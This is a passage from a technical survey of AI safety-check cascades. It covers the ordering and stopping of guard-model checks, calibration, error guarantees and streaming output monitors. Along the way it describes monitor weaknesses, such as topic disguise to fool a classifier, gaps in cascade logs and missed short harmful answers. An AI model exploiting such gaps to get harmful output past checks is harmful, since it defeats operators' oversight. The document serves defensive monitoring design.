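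The greedy rule's second choice depends on how common harmful outputs are. If more than about 1 output in 190 were harmful, the rule would run the topic check after the first specialist and use about 16 units. The problem gets worse with more subjects. With five equally common subjects and a specialist for each, running every specialist would take 50 units, while the best plan would still take 11.

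A real topic check sometimes names the wrong subject and sends the output to a specialist that can't judge it. If this happens to 4% of harmful outputs, coverage falls to 96%. Running both specialists on the 10% of outputs whose subject is least clear would use an average of 12 units per output instead of 11, and would probably recover most of that loss.

In *AFABench*, Schütz, Wu and colleagues (2025) built an artificial dataset around the same difficulty. A program can use one measurement, the context, to find which block of ten other measurements contains the useful ones, but the context alone gives no information about the answer. They can calculate how many measurements a program needs on average to be right every time, provided the data has no noise and every measurement costs the same.

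| Number of contexts | Greedy rule | Best plan |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.44 | 2.25 |
| 3 | 5.69 | 3.25 |
| 5 | 8.94 | 3.25 |

They then trained several methods on the version with five contexts. One reinforcement learning method learned to acquire the context consistently, though not always first, and was the most accurate on small budgets. Another never acquired it.

The Acquisition Conditioned Oracle beat the greedy methods on this dataset, but it never measures the context first because it plans each set of measurements as if it had to commit to the whole set in advance. In the biology and cyber example, a fixed set that catches all harm must include both specialists, for 20 units, and adding the topic check would only raise the total to 21. To find the 11-unit plan, a program must account for being able to choose the specialist after seeing the topic. Looking two steps ahead is enough here,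 and working backwards through all the states always finds the plan.

On the benchmark's other datasets, looking ahead helped less often. When the budget was an average across cases, greedy methods were frequently among the best. The Acquisition Conditioned Oracle did clearly better on data from a clinical trial and on pictures of clothing. Results from many of the reinforcement learning methods varied widely between training runs. When every case had the same budget, a fixed set of measurements was among the best methods on the datasets for diabetes, bank marketing and deaths in intensive care. Schütz and colleagues conclude that planning ahead helps little on many real datasets, and that greedy methods are a strong alternative because they train much faster.

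None of this data comes from safety checks, which may differ because companies build specialist checks for separate hazards. A check that shows which specialist check to use is therefore more likely to matter than a similar test would be in a table of blood tests.

### When greedy choice is provably good

The greedy rule achieves at least 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63%, of the benefit of the best possible plan with the same budget if two conditions hold. First, the expected benefit of running a check must never grow as the results of other checks come in, a property called adaptive submodularity. Second, an extra result must never reduce the expected total benefit. Golovin and Krause proved this in 2011, according to Aronsson and colleagues.

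Information about harm doesn't have this property. The topic check provides none at the start but some after the first specialist has run. The property can fail even when the checks make independent mistakes. In the running example, the information from L rises from 0.0087 bits to 0.14 bits after a flag from P. Gadgil and colleagues acknowledge that they can't offer a performance guarantee without this property, although the greedy rule worked well in their experiments.

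The greedy rule can also use a different measure of progress. Golovin and Krause proposed listing every pair of possible cases that require different decisions and weighting each pair by the product of the two cases' probabilities. A check is more valuable when its result rules out more of this total weight. This measure is adaptive submodular.

In the topic example, each pair consists of a harmful output and a harmless output, and each output can be about either subject. If the topic check shows that the output concerns biology, only the pairs in which both outputs concern biology remain. The topic check therefore rules out three-quarters of the pairs using 1 unit, while the biology check rules out about half using 10 units. The greedy rule now runs the topic check first and then the matching specialist, using 11 units in total.

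The guarantee applies to ruling out pairs, but an operator wants a good balance between errors and cost. Aronsson and colleagues warn that a policy can be close to the best at ruling out pairs and still balance errors and cost poorly. An operator with only a few checks can avoid this problem by calculating the best plan exactly.

### The gaps in the logs

Almost all of these methods learn from records that include every measurement and the correct answer, but a safety system's logs contain results only for the checks that ran. If P and L form a cascade, the logs contain L's verdict only for the 4.09% of responses that P escalated.

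Such logs can mislead a program that learns from them. L flags about 2.3% of the responses it reads in this cascade, but it would flag only 0.19% of all traffic. A program that applied the logged rate to all traffic would overestimate L's alarms by a factor of 12. The logs also don't show whether L would have caught the 50 harmful responses that P cleared, so a program trained on them can't learn that P misses a certain kind of attack. It would keep relying on P for those attacks, and the next set of logs would have the same gap.

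The remedy is to run every check on a random sample of responses, regardless of earlier results, as operators also do in audits. A 1% sample of the million responses would use about 310,000 units of compute, a quarter as much as the cascade, and would contain only about 10 harmful responses. Operators will therefore need to add known attacks and run all the checks on them too. They should then weight the two sources so that harmful responses make up the same share of the combined data as they do in real traffic.

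Aronsson and colleagues mention a few studies in which the program learns while in use, paying for each measurement. A safety system that learned this way would still need to know whether the responses it released were harmful, which most services never find out.

### Topic classifiers and routers for safety checks

OpenAI uses a topic check in its safeguards against biological misuse. A fast classifier checks whether content concerns biology. If it does, a reasoning model reads it and decides whether the user may see it. The order is fixed, but the classifier selects content only by topic and leaves the judgement of harm to the reasoning model.

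Suppose the specialists stay the same as before and each check takes the same number of units, but only 1% of outputs concern biology, 1% concern cybersecurity, and all the harm lies in that 2%. Most traffic now concerns neither subject, and a topic check result of "neither" shows that an output is safe. Even the greedy rule would choose the topic check first, because it provides 0.0057 bits per unit, compared with 0.0005 for either specialist. Running it first takes an average of 1.2 units per output, while running both specialists on every output takes almost 20.

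Coverage is the product of the two stages' rates, so the reviewer's recall alone overstates what the system catches. Attackers can also target the topic classifier by disguising the subject, as in the "food flavorings" attack, so the classifier should read the output together with the prompt.

Guard models are language models trained as safety classifiers. *SafeRoute*, a 2025 paper, trains a small classifier called a router to decide whether a small or a large guard model should check each input. The router is trained on examples that both models have classified, and it learns to send the large model inputs similar to those that only the large model got right. This is meant to avoid the weakness of confidence rules, which also escalate inputs that are hard for both models.

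The definition of a hard example leaves out the opposite case, in which the small model is right and the large one is wrong. In the discussion of confidence rules, the first check was wrong on 45% of one group of outputs and 10% of the other, while the second was wrong on 40% and 1%. If the two checks make independent mistakes, the figures are as follows.

| Per hundred outputs | First group | Second group |
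|---|---|---|
| Small model wrong, large model right | 27 | 9.9 |
| Small model right, large model wrong | 22 | 0.9 |
| Errors removed by using the large model | 5 | 9 |

Like the confidence rule, a router trained only on the first row would mistakenly send the first group to the large model before the second, although the second group benefits almost twice as much. A router trained to predict the last row would put the groups in the right order. For safety checks, the training should also weight missed harmful outputs by *H* and wrongly blocked harmless ones by *B*, because a large model can make fewer errors overall than a small one and still miss more attacks.

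## Deciding when to stop checking

Each finished check changes the estimated probability that a response is harmful. Checking should stop when the time and resources needed for the next check outweigh the benefit its result could bring, so the operator needs to keep that estimate up to date and have a measure of how bad a wrong decision would be.

### Adding up the evidence

The arithmetic is easiest in odds, the number of harmful responses for each harmless one. Before any check, the odds in the running example are 1 to 999. Bayes' rule gives the odds after each result:

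odds after the result = odds before it × likelihood ratio of the result

The likelihood ratio of a check's result is the probability of that result if the response is harmful, divided by its probability if the response is harmless. P flags 95% of harmful responses and 4% of harmless ones, so the ratio for its flag is 0.95/0.04, or 23.75.

| Check | Likelihood ratio of a flag | Likelihood ratio of a clear result |
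|---|---|---|
| P | 23.75 | 0.052 |
| S, as a screen | 4.9 | 0.025 |
| L | 950 | 0.050 |

If all three checks flag a response, its probability of harm rises from 0.1% to 2.3% after P, 10.4% after S and 99.1% after L.

A clear result from L doesn't fully cancel an earlier flag. A response that P flags and L clears has a 0.12% chance of being harmful, slightly above the base rate for unchecked responses. If S flagged it too, the chance is 0.58%, nearly six times the base rate. The one-threshold cascades described earlier release the response in both cases.

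Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the checks make their mistakes independently within each class. Suppose S flags half of P's false alarms instead of the usual 20%. The ratio for its flag then falls to 1.96, and the probability after both flags falls from 10.4% to 4.5%. This is another reason to measure S on the responses that P flags.

### Wald's test

Abraham Wald developed the classic stopping rule, the sequential probability ratio test, in the 1940s after seeing weapons tests continue long after the answer was obvious. The test multiplies the likelihood ratios from each check as results arrive. It blocks the output if the product reaches an upper boundary, releases it if the product reaches a lower one, and otherwise runs another check.

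The boundaries come from the error rates that the operator will accept. Let *α* be the permitted false positive rate and *β* the permitted share of harmful outputs missed. Then, approximately,

upper boundary = (1 − *β*)/*α*

lower boundary = *β*/(1 − *α*)

Every sequence of results that ends at the upper boundary is more probable for a harmful output than for a harmless one, by a factor at least as large as the boundary. Together, these sequences have probability 1 − *β* for harmful outputs and *α* for harmless ones, so the boundary can be at most (1 − *β*)/*α*. The formula is approximate because the product usually overshoots the boundary.

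For example, suppose a reasoning reviewer's verdict varies from run to run. Each run flags a harmful response with probability 70% and a harmless one with probability 30%, independently of the other runs. If the operator permits 5% errors of each kind, the boundaries are 19 and 1/19. Each flag multiplies the product by 7/3, and each run without a flag multiplies it by 3/7, so the test stops when one verdict has occurred four more times than the other. The test takes 9.3 runs on average and is wrong 3.3% of the time. A fixed-size majority vote would need 19 runs to be as accurate.

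Wald and Wolfowitz (1948) proved in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test* that Wald's test needs the fewest observations on average among all tests with error rates no higher than its own, whichever hypothesis is true.

Two recent papers use the test in a similar way. *ConSol* (2025) stops sampling a language model's answers to a question once one answer clearly dominates. *Sequential Anytime Valid Tests for Efficient Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) does the same, and notes that evidence about the leading answer no longer applies when another answer takes the lead. A safety reviewer avoids this problem because the two hypotheses, harmful and harmless, never change. However, repeated runs of the reviewer are unlikely to be independent. If it fails to recognise a type of attack, it may clear the same response 19 times out of 19.

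A set of different safety checks fits Wald's assumptions even less well. His theorem concerns the number of observations, but one run of L uses as much compute as 3,000 runs of P. There are also too few checks. Suppose an operator runs P, S and L in that order and permits 0.1% false positives and 10% misses, which gives boundaries of 900 and 0.1. If P doesn't flag a response, the test ends. If P does flag it, the product stays between the boundaries whatever S finds, so L always has to run.

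About 8,100 responses then finish all three checks without reaching either boundary. Releasing them all would raise the miss rate to 11.6%, and blocking them all would raise the false positive rate to 0.8%, so either choice breaks a limit. Following L's verdict on them meets both limits, but it gives the same result as running P and then L, so the compute used for S is wasted.

Wald's boundaries also don't depend on the base rate. If a response reaches the upper boundary of 900 exactly, its probability of harm is only 47%. Whether to block it depends on how much harm a miss or a false block would do, and neither is an input to the test.

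### Pricing the next check

A rule based on cost uses those figures directly. Run the next check only if the expected loss it prevents is greater than its price. To keep the sums simple, suppose that only a flag from L can block a response, and ignore delay and L's few false blocks. Let *q* be the current probability of harm, *r* the share of harmful responses that L catches and *c* the compute it uses. L is worth running if

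*q* × *r* × *H* > *c*

where *H* is still the harm from releasing one harmful output. After P flags, *q* is 2.3%, so L pays for itself if *H* is more than 30/(0.0232 × 0.95), or about 1,360 units. The table gives the break-even value for other results.

| Results so far | Probability of harm | L pays for itself if *H* exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 31,600 |
| P clears | 0.0052% | 606,000 |
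| P flags | 2.3% | 1,360 |
| P flags, S clears | 0.059% | 53,200 |
| P flags, S flags | 10.4% | 303 |

The right place to stop therefore depends on the hazard. If a rude remark does 200 units of harm, L isn't worth running even after two flags. If bad financial advice does 10,000 units of harm, L should run if P flags the response but not if P clears it. If a working recipe for a nerve agent does 1 million units of harm or more, L should run even on responses that P has cleared. One service can apply all three policies to the same traffic by using a separate value of *H* for each hazard.

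Accounting for false blocks changes these figures only slightly. If a false block costs 1,000 units, L's 0.1% false positive rate adds about one unit to the cost of running L, and the break-even value after a flag from P rises from 1,360 to about 1,400. Delay could matter more because L takes two seconds, but the operator would first have to assign a cost to a user's wait.

### Looking further ahead

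The rule can stop too early because it evaluates each check separately. Suppose *H* is 500 units and P has just flagged a response. L would prevent an expected loss of 11 units but costs 30. S prevents nothing by itself, because its flag can't block a response. Neither check is worth running on its own, so the rule releases the response.

Running S first, and then L only on the responses S flags, is better. For every 1,000 responses that P flags, S uses 1,000 units and flags 218 responses. Running L on those 218 uses about 6,500 units and catches 21.6 harmful responses, which prevents 10,800 units of harm. The operator gains about 3,300 units overall.

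The next table gives the best plan for each range of *H*, assuming the checks make independent mistakes.

| Harm from one miss (units) | Best plan once P has run |
|---|---|
| Below 349 | Stop |
| 349 to 50,900 | If P flags, run S, then L if S flags |
| 50,900 to 144,000 | If P flags, run L |
| 144,000 to 23 million | If P flags, run L; if P clears, run S, then L if S flags |
| Above 23 million | Run L on every response |

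For a response that P has cleared, further checks become worthwhile at 144,000 units, far below the 606,000 in the previous table. The last boundary is the least reliable because it depends on P and S both missing only one harmful response in a million, a rate too low for most operators to measure.

Aronsson and colleagues define the value of a state when at most *k* more measurements are allowed. The simple rule sets *k* to 1. Setting *k* to the number of remaining checks gives the exact answer, as does working backwards through every state.

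### What a deadline changes

A deadline limits which checks can still finish, so it changes the value of continuing to check. This example uses the losses from the previous section, 100,000 units for a miss and 1,000 for a false block, and allows the operator to block a response without L's verdict. After a flag from P, running L gives an expected loss of 147 units. If less than two seconds remain, L can't finish, and the best choice is to run S and follow its verdict, for an expected loss of 243. If there isn't time for S either, the best choice is to block at once, for an expected loss of 977.

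In *Sequential Hypothesis Testing under Stochastic Deadlines*, Frazier and Yu (2007) study a decision-maker who knows how probable each possible deadline is, but not which one will apply. The decision-maker receives one piece of evidence at each time step and incurs a small penalty for waiting. The penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and at least 0.5 for missing the deadline.

The best plan still has an upper and a lower boundary on the probability, but they move towards each other over time and eventually meet. At any given probability, the expected loss from stopping with a wrong answer is the same early or late, but waiting another step becomes less attractive as the deadline approaches because the risk of running out of time grows. Without a deadline, the boundaries stay fixed, as in Wald's test.

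In simulations with an average deadline of 40 steps, the boundaries closed earlier when the deadline was less predictable. A shorter average deadline or a larger penalty for missing the deadline had the same effect. An operator whose checks vary in speed under load should therefore stop checking sooner than one whose checks always take the same time.

Frazier and Yu treat both kinds of wrong answer as equally bad, so their boundaries converge on 50%. With the losses above, releasing and blocking have the same expected loss when the probability of harm is about 1%, so the boundaries would converge on 1%. The proof also assumes that the deadline becomes more likely to arrive the longer the wait has lasted. That would be false for a system that sometimes fails in the first 100 milliseconds and otherwise allows several seconds.

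### Scores that are not probabilities

The cost-based rule needs well-calibrated checks. If a check is well calibrated, then, for example, about 10% of the outputs it gives a 10% chance of harm are in fact harmful. If a check instead reports a 2% chance when the true chance is 0.2%, the operator will run L even when it costs up to ten times what the true risk justifies.

*On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested nine guard models on 12 benchmarks. It measured expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across verdicts grouped by confidence. The lowest average error of any model was 14.4% on prompts and 11.4% on responses, and the team considers anything above 10% poor. Several models gave most of their verdicts with more than 90% confidence. On jailbreak prompts, the guard model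 WildGuard had an F1 score of 92.8% but a calibration error of 34.9%, so a check can classify attacks well and still give misleading probabilities.

Newer guards vary in how reliable their confidence is. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports an average error of 8.75% for its own model and less reliable confidence for two of the strongest classifiers, Qwen3Guard and WildGuard. Reasoning reviewers can be even less reliable. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026), 99.8% of one such reviewer's scores were almost exactly 0 or 1, which left no useful range for setting a threshold. With false positives limited to 1%, the reviewer kept about a tenth of its recall. A guard that gave only a label had a calibration error of 4.3%, which temperature scaling (dividing all the logits by one constant) reduced to 1.5%.

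Even a well-calibrated score needs converting if harm was more common in the training data than in real traffic. Suppose a classifier was trained on data in which half the examples were harmful, and it gives an output a score of 0.9. That score corresponds to odds of 9 to 1, and the odds in the training data were 1 to 1, so the likelihood ratio is 9. At the running example's base rate, the probability of harm is about 0.9% rather than 90%.

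Poorly calibrated scores can still be useful for ranking. *CorrectGuard* (2026) tested models that estimate whether a guardrail's verdict is correct. On unfamiliar data, even the best had a calibration error of about 20 percentage points, but all of them ranked verdicts well. A good ranking is enough to choose the most suspicious 4% of traffic to send to L, but not to determine whether 4% is the right share.

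Calibration also affects how well a threshold carries over to new data. In *UniGuard* (2026), a guard decided the cases it was confident about and deferred the rest to a person or a stronger model. With a threshold tuned on development data, the guard decided about three-quarters of the test cases itself when calibrated, and about two-fifths without the calibration step.

### Guarantees on error rates

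Risk-control methods work with any score, calibrated or not. The operator chooses a limit on the error rate, and the method uses labelled examples to find a score threshold that keeps errors within that limit. In *Fast yet Safe*, Jazbec, Timans and colleagues (2024) applied such methods to neural networks that can stop at an early layer when their confidence is high enough.

The weaker of two possible guarantees keeps the error rate within the limit on average over all the calibration samples the operator might have drawn, so an unlucky sample can still lead to a higher rate. The stronger one keeps it within the limit for, say, 90% of possible samples. In a test with 100 calibration images and a 5% limit on the loss of accuracy, the networks ran about 61% fewer layers under the weaker guarantee and 46% fewer under the stronger. The gap narrowed with more calibration data.

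These limits apply to the average over all inputs, so in the running example a service could meet a 1% limit by releasing everything. To prevent this, the limit has to apply to harmful outputs alone.

Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, show how to set one. Take *n* harmful examples and choose the least strict threshold for which

(number missed + 1)/(*n* + 1) ≤ permitted miss rate

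With 300 examples and a 5% limit, the threshold may miss up to 14 of them. A 1% limit requires at least 99 examples, and with exactly 99, the threshold may not miss any. The stronger guarantee, at 95% confidence, requires at least 299 examples for the same 1% limit.

The calculation assumes that a stricter threshold never increases the error rate. This holds for misses in a one-threshold cascade, because lowering the screen's threshold sends more responses to the second check without losing any catches. The assumption can fail in other early-stopping systems. *Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting* (2025) found that it failed for many of the models and datasets tested, and used Learn Then Test, a method that doesn't need the assumption.

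### Sequential tests for monitoring language models

*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) adapts sequential testing to AI agents, which work through a task in many steps. After each step, a verifier model scores the work so far. The program then estimates how many times more probable the whole series of scores is if the agent will fail than if it will succeed, and raises an alarm when this ratio exceeds a threshold. The test has no lower threshold, so it never stops early to approve a run.

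If the ratio is exact, a boundary of 1/*α* keeps the false alarm rate at or below *α*, however many steps the agent takes. For a 0.1% limit, the boundary is 1,000. The scores don't have to be independent, because the ratio covers the whole series. In practice, the program has to estimate the ratio, using a classifier trained for each step. Estimation errors can break the guarantee, so the team sets the boundary from the highest ratio reached by each successful run in a calibration set.

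On one question-answering dataset, with false alarms limited to 40%, the method caught 78% of failing runs and raised false alarms on 31% of successful ones. A simple cutoff on the verifier's raw score caught 84% of failing runs but raised false alarms on 60% of successful ones. Recalibrating the scores didn't reliably keep false alarms within the limit. A calibrated score gives the chance that a run will succeed, but the false alarm rate depends on how many successful runs ever drop below the cutoff. Each additional check gives them another chance to do so.

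Schirmer and colleagues compared this sequential test with a single fixed threshold set by risk control, using mathematics problems and two sets of harmful exchanges. Both methods kept false alarms within the limit on the harmful exchanges. The sequential test caught more harm in conversations with red-teamers, while the fixed threshold caught more in single exchanges, where the underlying classifier had learned to detect harm token by token. Every method caught less than 80% of the harm in the red-teaming conversations because Llama Guard's scores were too weak.

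The fixed threshold also raised its correct alarms earlier. That comparison counts only the harmful outputs that each method caught, so a method that also catches difficult cases, but late, can look slower. Sadhuka and colleagues found that their test was faster than a fixed threshold, though they used different tasks and a different measure of speed. The fixed threshold is simpler, and Schirmer and colleagues show how to use it to limit misses as well as false alarms.

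### When the traffic changes

All these guarantees assume that the calibration examples come from the same source as the live traffic. *Available Guardrails* (2026) tested a violation of this assumption on a system that should act only on requests within its scope. When out-of-scope requests rose to 30% of traffic, the precision of an unchanged policy (the share of its accepted decisions that were correct) fell to 75.3%. Reweighting the calibration data for the new mix restored precision to 93.5%, but the system then decided only 45.5% of cases itself.

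A change in the base rate alone affects the cost-based rule but not a limit on the share of harmful outputs missed, because that share is calculated from harmful outputs only. If harmful responses became ten times as common in the running example, a response flagged by P would have a 19% chance of being harmful instead of 2.3%, and running L would be worthwhile at about 160 units instead of 1,360. An operator who can estimate the new base rate only has to update the starting odds.

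New kinds of attack are harder to handle because they change the likelihood ratios. Reweighting old examples can't help if none of them resemble the new attack, so the operator needs fresh labels. In *Available Guardrails*, when the correct answers changed but the inputs looked the same, fresh labels restored precision, but doing so roughly halved the share of cases the system could decide. Monitoring also reacted too slowly to protect the traffic the system had already served.

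## Checking a response while it is being written

The stopping rules above apply to finished responses, but most chat services stream their responses, showing each word as the model produces it. A check on the complete text then either comes after the user has seen the response or, as in the first section, delays the first word until the whole response is ready. To keep streaming, a service has to check unfinished text, often many times per response.

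### Hold everything, hold a window, or cut off

An operator can choose among three designs:

- Hold the whole response, check it once and then show it.
- Hold back a short window of text, check it along with everything before it, and show it if the check clears it.
- Show the text at once, check it in parallel, and cut the response off if the check flags it.

Suppose a model writes 60 tokens a second, so a 992-token response takes 16.5 seconds. A check runs after every 32 tokens and takes 300 milliseconds.

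If the service shows text immediately, the worst case is harm that begins with the first token of a window. The reader then sees 50 harmful tokens, 32 before the check starts and 18 while it runs. If harm is equally likely to begin at any token in the window, the average is about 35.

The model takes 533 milliseconds to fill a window and the check takes 300, so if the service holds back each window until its check finishes, the first text appears after 833 milliseconds. The model keeps writing during the check, so the service can then display text at normal speed, 833 milliseconds behind the model.

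| Design | First text appears after | Harmful text shown before the stop |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the whole response | 16.8 s | none |
| Hold back each window | 0.83 s | none from the flagged window |
| Show at once, cut off on a flag | 0.02 s | up to 50 tokens |

If the window is *w* tokens, the model generates *v* tokens per second and a check takes *t* seconds, the delay in one design is *w*/*v* + *t* seconds and the exposure in the other is *w* + *vt* tokens. A check that takes 50 milliseconds, like check S, would reduce the delay to 583 milliseconds and the exposure to 35 tokens. Halving the window instead would have almost the same effect, but it would double the number of checks, and each check would still be running when the next one started.

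These figures apply only if the check detects harm in the window where it begins. If the opening steps of a dangerous recipe look like ordinary cooking, both designs will show them to the user. Preventing this requires holding the whole response until the check is complete.

The right design also depends on the hazard. Fifty tokens are enough for a home address or a card number but seldom for usable instructions on making a weapon. An operator could therefore hold back a window of tokens for checking to prevent leaks of personal data, and rely on cutting the response off partway to prevent long instructions from being completed.

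Windows can vary in length. *SentGuard* (2026) checks each completed sentence while the model writes the next, and releases only sentences that pass. It argues that single tokens carry too little meaning for stable decisions. The delay varies with sentence length, and a 60-token sentence would take a second to write before its check could start.

A service that holds back text can replace it instead of ending the response. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, tests this with a 40-token buffer. When the monitor flags the text, the system goes back and steers the model towards a safer continuation. On a test set made up mostly of harmful prompts, the share of safe responses rose from 47.5% to 85.7%. The average delay was 70 extra tokens, or about 1.2 seconds at 60 tokens a second. Ordinary traffic would trigger far fewer rewrites, so the average delay would be shorter.

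### Many looks at one response

Checking a 992-token response every 32 tokens takes 31 checks. Suppose each check wrongly flags a harmless text 0.1% of the time and a single flag ends the response. If the false alarms are independent, the service wrongly stops 3.05% of harmless responses. If the same responses cause false alarms at every check, it wrongly stops only 0.1%. The true figure is probably in between, because consecutive checks cover mostly the same text. In the running example, the service would stop between 999 and about 30,500 harmless responses.

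Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Judgment to Interference*, measured a much larger effect. They trained a 7-billion-parameter classifier on complete responses, and it wrongly flagged 6.7% of the harmless ones in the test set. When they ran it after every token, it wrongly stopped 36.8% of them, even though they could require up to ten flagged tokens before stopping a response. Repeated checking explains only part of this increase, because the classifier was not trained on unfinished text.

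A stricter threshold reduces these false stops but misses more harm. A false-alarm rate of 0.0032% per look (0.1% divided by 31) keeps the total at or below 0.1%, no matter how the false alarms overlap. But a rate of one in 31,000 is hard to measure. It is easier to record the highest score each harmless test response reaches over all its looks, then set the threshold so that only 0.1% of responses exceed it, or about ten out of 10,000. This accounts for the overlap automatically.

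Another remedy is to require more than one flag before stopping a response. If a service waits for two flags in a row, independent false alarms will almost never stop a harmless response. But if half of all false alarms repeat at the next check, the service may still stop up to 1.5% of harmless responses. With checks every 32 tokens, waiting for a second flag also raises the worst-case exposure from 50 tokens to 82.

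A monitor that scores every token can wait for a second flag with almost no delay, because the next token arrives 17 milliseconds later. Qwen3Guard's streaming version requires two flagged tokens in a row. Li and colleagues instead stop a response once it contains *k* flagged tokens, wherever they are. As they raised *k*, the share of stops that were correct rose from about 84% to 98%, while recall fell from about 99% to 91%. Their count never resets, so a long harmless response is more likely to reach *k* than a short one. The 16-token averaging in Anthropic's probes also reduces the effect of isolated high scores.

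A monitor that needs many flagged tokens before it stops a response can miss short harmful answers. In *HaloGuard 2.0*, Lenin, Sangameswaran and S (2026) use a monitor that stops a response if one token scores at least 0.975 or two consecutive tokens score at least 0.70. They rejected rules that need long runs of high scores because these cannot stop a harmful answer of one to three tokens. Few benchmarks contain such answers, so a monitor with this weakness can still score well on them.

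The operator can also check less often. Checking after 32, 64, 128, 256, 512 and 992 tokens requires six checks instead of 31 and limits false stops to 0.6%, but up to 498 tokens of harmful text could appear late in the response. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) studies checks at a few points like these. It notes that monitoring lets a service answer suspicious prompts instead of rejecting them, at the risk that some harmful text appears before the service stops the response.

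The threshold can also change as the model writes. *LLM Safety From Within* (2026) suggests making it stricter on harm as the model moves from its reasoning to its final response. This makes sense if the reader sees only the final response.

### Monitors trained on partial text

An ordinary classifier has to reprocess everything written so far at each check. Checking a 992-token response 31 times as it is written therefore means processing 15,872 tokens, 16 times the response's length. A streaming monitor keeps its intermediate results, so it processes each token only once. When the Qwen team compared the two approaches, the streaming version's running time grew almost in proportion to the length of the response, while the time for repeated full checks grew much faster.

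As with Anthropic's probes, training is the difficult part. Most datasets give each response a single label, so researchers need another way to train a monitor to detect where harm begins.

Li and colleagues built a dataset of 29,000 prompts and responses to train their Streaming Content Monitor. A language model labelled each sentence, and a program then marked the nouns, verbs and adjectives in harmful sentences as harmful. The monitor was also trained on the label of the whole response, with a penalty when its predictions for the tokens and the response disagreed. The word labels are crude because a harmful sentence can contain ordinary nouns. *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese company Ant Group, reports that a manual inspection found substantial noise in these labels.

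The Qwen team looked for the point where harm becomes likely. From each point in an unsafe response, several models wrote possible continuations. The team marked harm as beginning at the earliest point where two conditions held:

- At least 85% of the continuations were unsafe or controversial.
- A separate language model judged the text so far to be unsafe already.

The second condition is necessary because a model may continue a harmless opening in a harmful way. The method needs many generated texts for every training response.

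In their second round of training, Lenin and colleagues avoided this search by generating the safe opening and the harmful continuation separately, so they knew exactly where the harm began.

Other monitors don't need such labels. Ant Group's SingProbe reads the guarded model's activations and learns from whole-response labels. As in Anthropic's method, training gives more weight to tokens with high scores, but only once the scores differ enough to be informative. *NExT-Guard* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) starts from a trained classifier for complete responses. It uses a sparse autoencoder, which splits a model's activations into many separate features, to find the roughly 32 features that best distinguish unsafe from safe responses. The monitor then tracks those features token by token.

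Detailed labels may not be worth collecting. *Kelp* (2025) describes a monitor trained on Li and colleagues' dataset without these labels. Its F1, averaged over harmful and harmless responses, was 97.6%, and Li and colleagues report 97.5% for their monitor of the same size.

The table shows the results each team reports for its own monitor. The F1 figures come from different tests, except those for Qwen3Guard-Stream and HaloGuard 2.0, which come from the same six benchmarks.

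| Monitor | How training marks the start of harm | F1 | Timing or delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Streaming Content Monitor, 7B | Labelled sentences, then word types | 97.5% on its own dataset | Sees 18% of the response on average |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream, 4B | Trial continuations and a judge | 81.0% on six benchmarks | First flag in the right sentence for 86% of responses (all sizes) |
| HaloGuard 2.0, 0.8B | Separately written opening and harm | 83.6% on the same six | 23.7 ms per step for 64 responses at once |
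| SingProbe on Ling-3.0-flash | No marking | 87.3% on eight benchmarks | Less than 0.5% added to serving time |
| NExT-Guard, 8B | No marking | 84.3% on three benchmarks | Stops close to where people marked the harm |

The version of Qwen3Guard that judges partial text scores about two F1 points lower than the version that reads complete responses. It detects unsafe content later when the model it monitors writes out its reasoning. In that setting, it detected unsafe content within 128 tokens in about 67% of cases, or about two seconds at 60 tokens a second.

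The Streaming Content Monitor's 97.5% score doesn't carry over to other data. When Fang and colleagues tested it on three standard benchmarks, its average F1 was 74.5%. They may be biased because they are developing a rival system, but a large drop on unfamiliar data is common for monitors trained and tested on one dataset.

A monitor that stops a response after seeing only 18% of it may have detected harm quickly, or it may have stopped before any harm appeared. Fang and colleagues had people mark the first harmful token in 300 responses, and the Streaming Content Monitor and Qwen3Guard-Stream both tended to stop before that token. An early stop does no damage if the response is about to become harmful, but a monitor that reacts to the prompt or to isolated words will also stop harmless responses to the same prompt.

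Lenin and colleagues tested whether their monitor was judging the response or only the prompt by pairing a safe and an unsafe response to the same prompt. After ordinary training, the monitor judged only 13.9% of the pairs correctly. This was because only 2.2% of the unsafe responses in the training data contained any safe text before the harm, so judging the prompt alone usually gave the right answer during training.

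They then trained a copy of the monitor on 106,043 new responses, in which each safe response had an unsafe twin and about half of the unsafe ones began safely. In an earlier round of this work, the copy alone did worse on the benchmarks than the original. Averaging the weights of the two models raised F1 from 72.8% to 83.6% and reduced false positives from 1,465 to 912.

This improvement is probably overstated. Lenin and colleagues designed the new training data partly around the monitor's errors on the same six benchmarks, although they excluded the benchmark texts. They also chose the thresholds on those benchmarks. Choosing them on one half and testing on the other gave 83.3%, but this corrects only for the choice of thresholds. The monitor still missed 30% of the harmful responses in one benchmark.

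NExT-Guard's average lead also comes almost entirely from one benchmark, where it scored 88.8% and the best earlier streaming monitor scored 63.7%. It was 3.4 points behind on one of the other two benchmarks and 0.2 points ahead on the other.

SingProbe has the best evidence on timing, because Ant Group built a benchmark to test it. The benchmark includes refusals of harmful requests, safe openings that continue safely, and disclaimers followed by harmful text. On average across three such test sets, SingProbe scored a random harmful token above a random harmless one 94.8% of the time, compared with 89.9% for the best Qwen3Guard-Stream model. Ant Group's reproduction of Anthropic's training method, on the same model and data, also reached 94.8%. The advantage therefore seems to come from reading the guarded model's activations or from the training data, not from the new weighting.

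SingProbe wrongly flagged 0.01% of responses on average across five sets of ordinary tasks, such as mathematics and programming. This figure is based on the highest score in each response, so it already accounts for repeated checks. HaloGuard 2.0's 912 false positives were about 14% of the harmless responses in its six benchmarks. Many of those responses deal with dangerous-sounding topics, so neither figure can be used to predict the rate on a service that handles both ordinary tasks and such topics.

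A monitor must also keep up with the model. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) measures this by dividing the monitor's time per decision by the model's time per token. If the ratio is below 1, the verdict arrives before the next token. If it is between 1 and 2, about one extra token may appear before the verdict, and higher ratios allow more.

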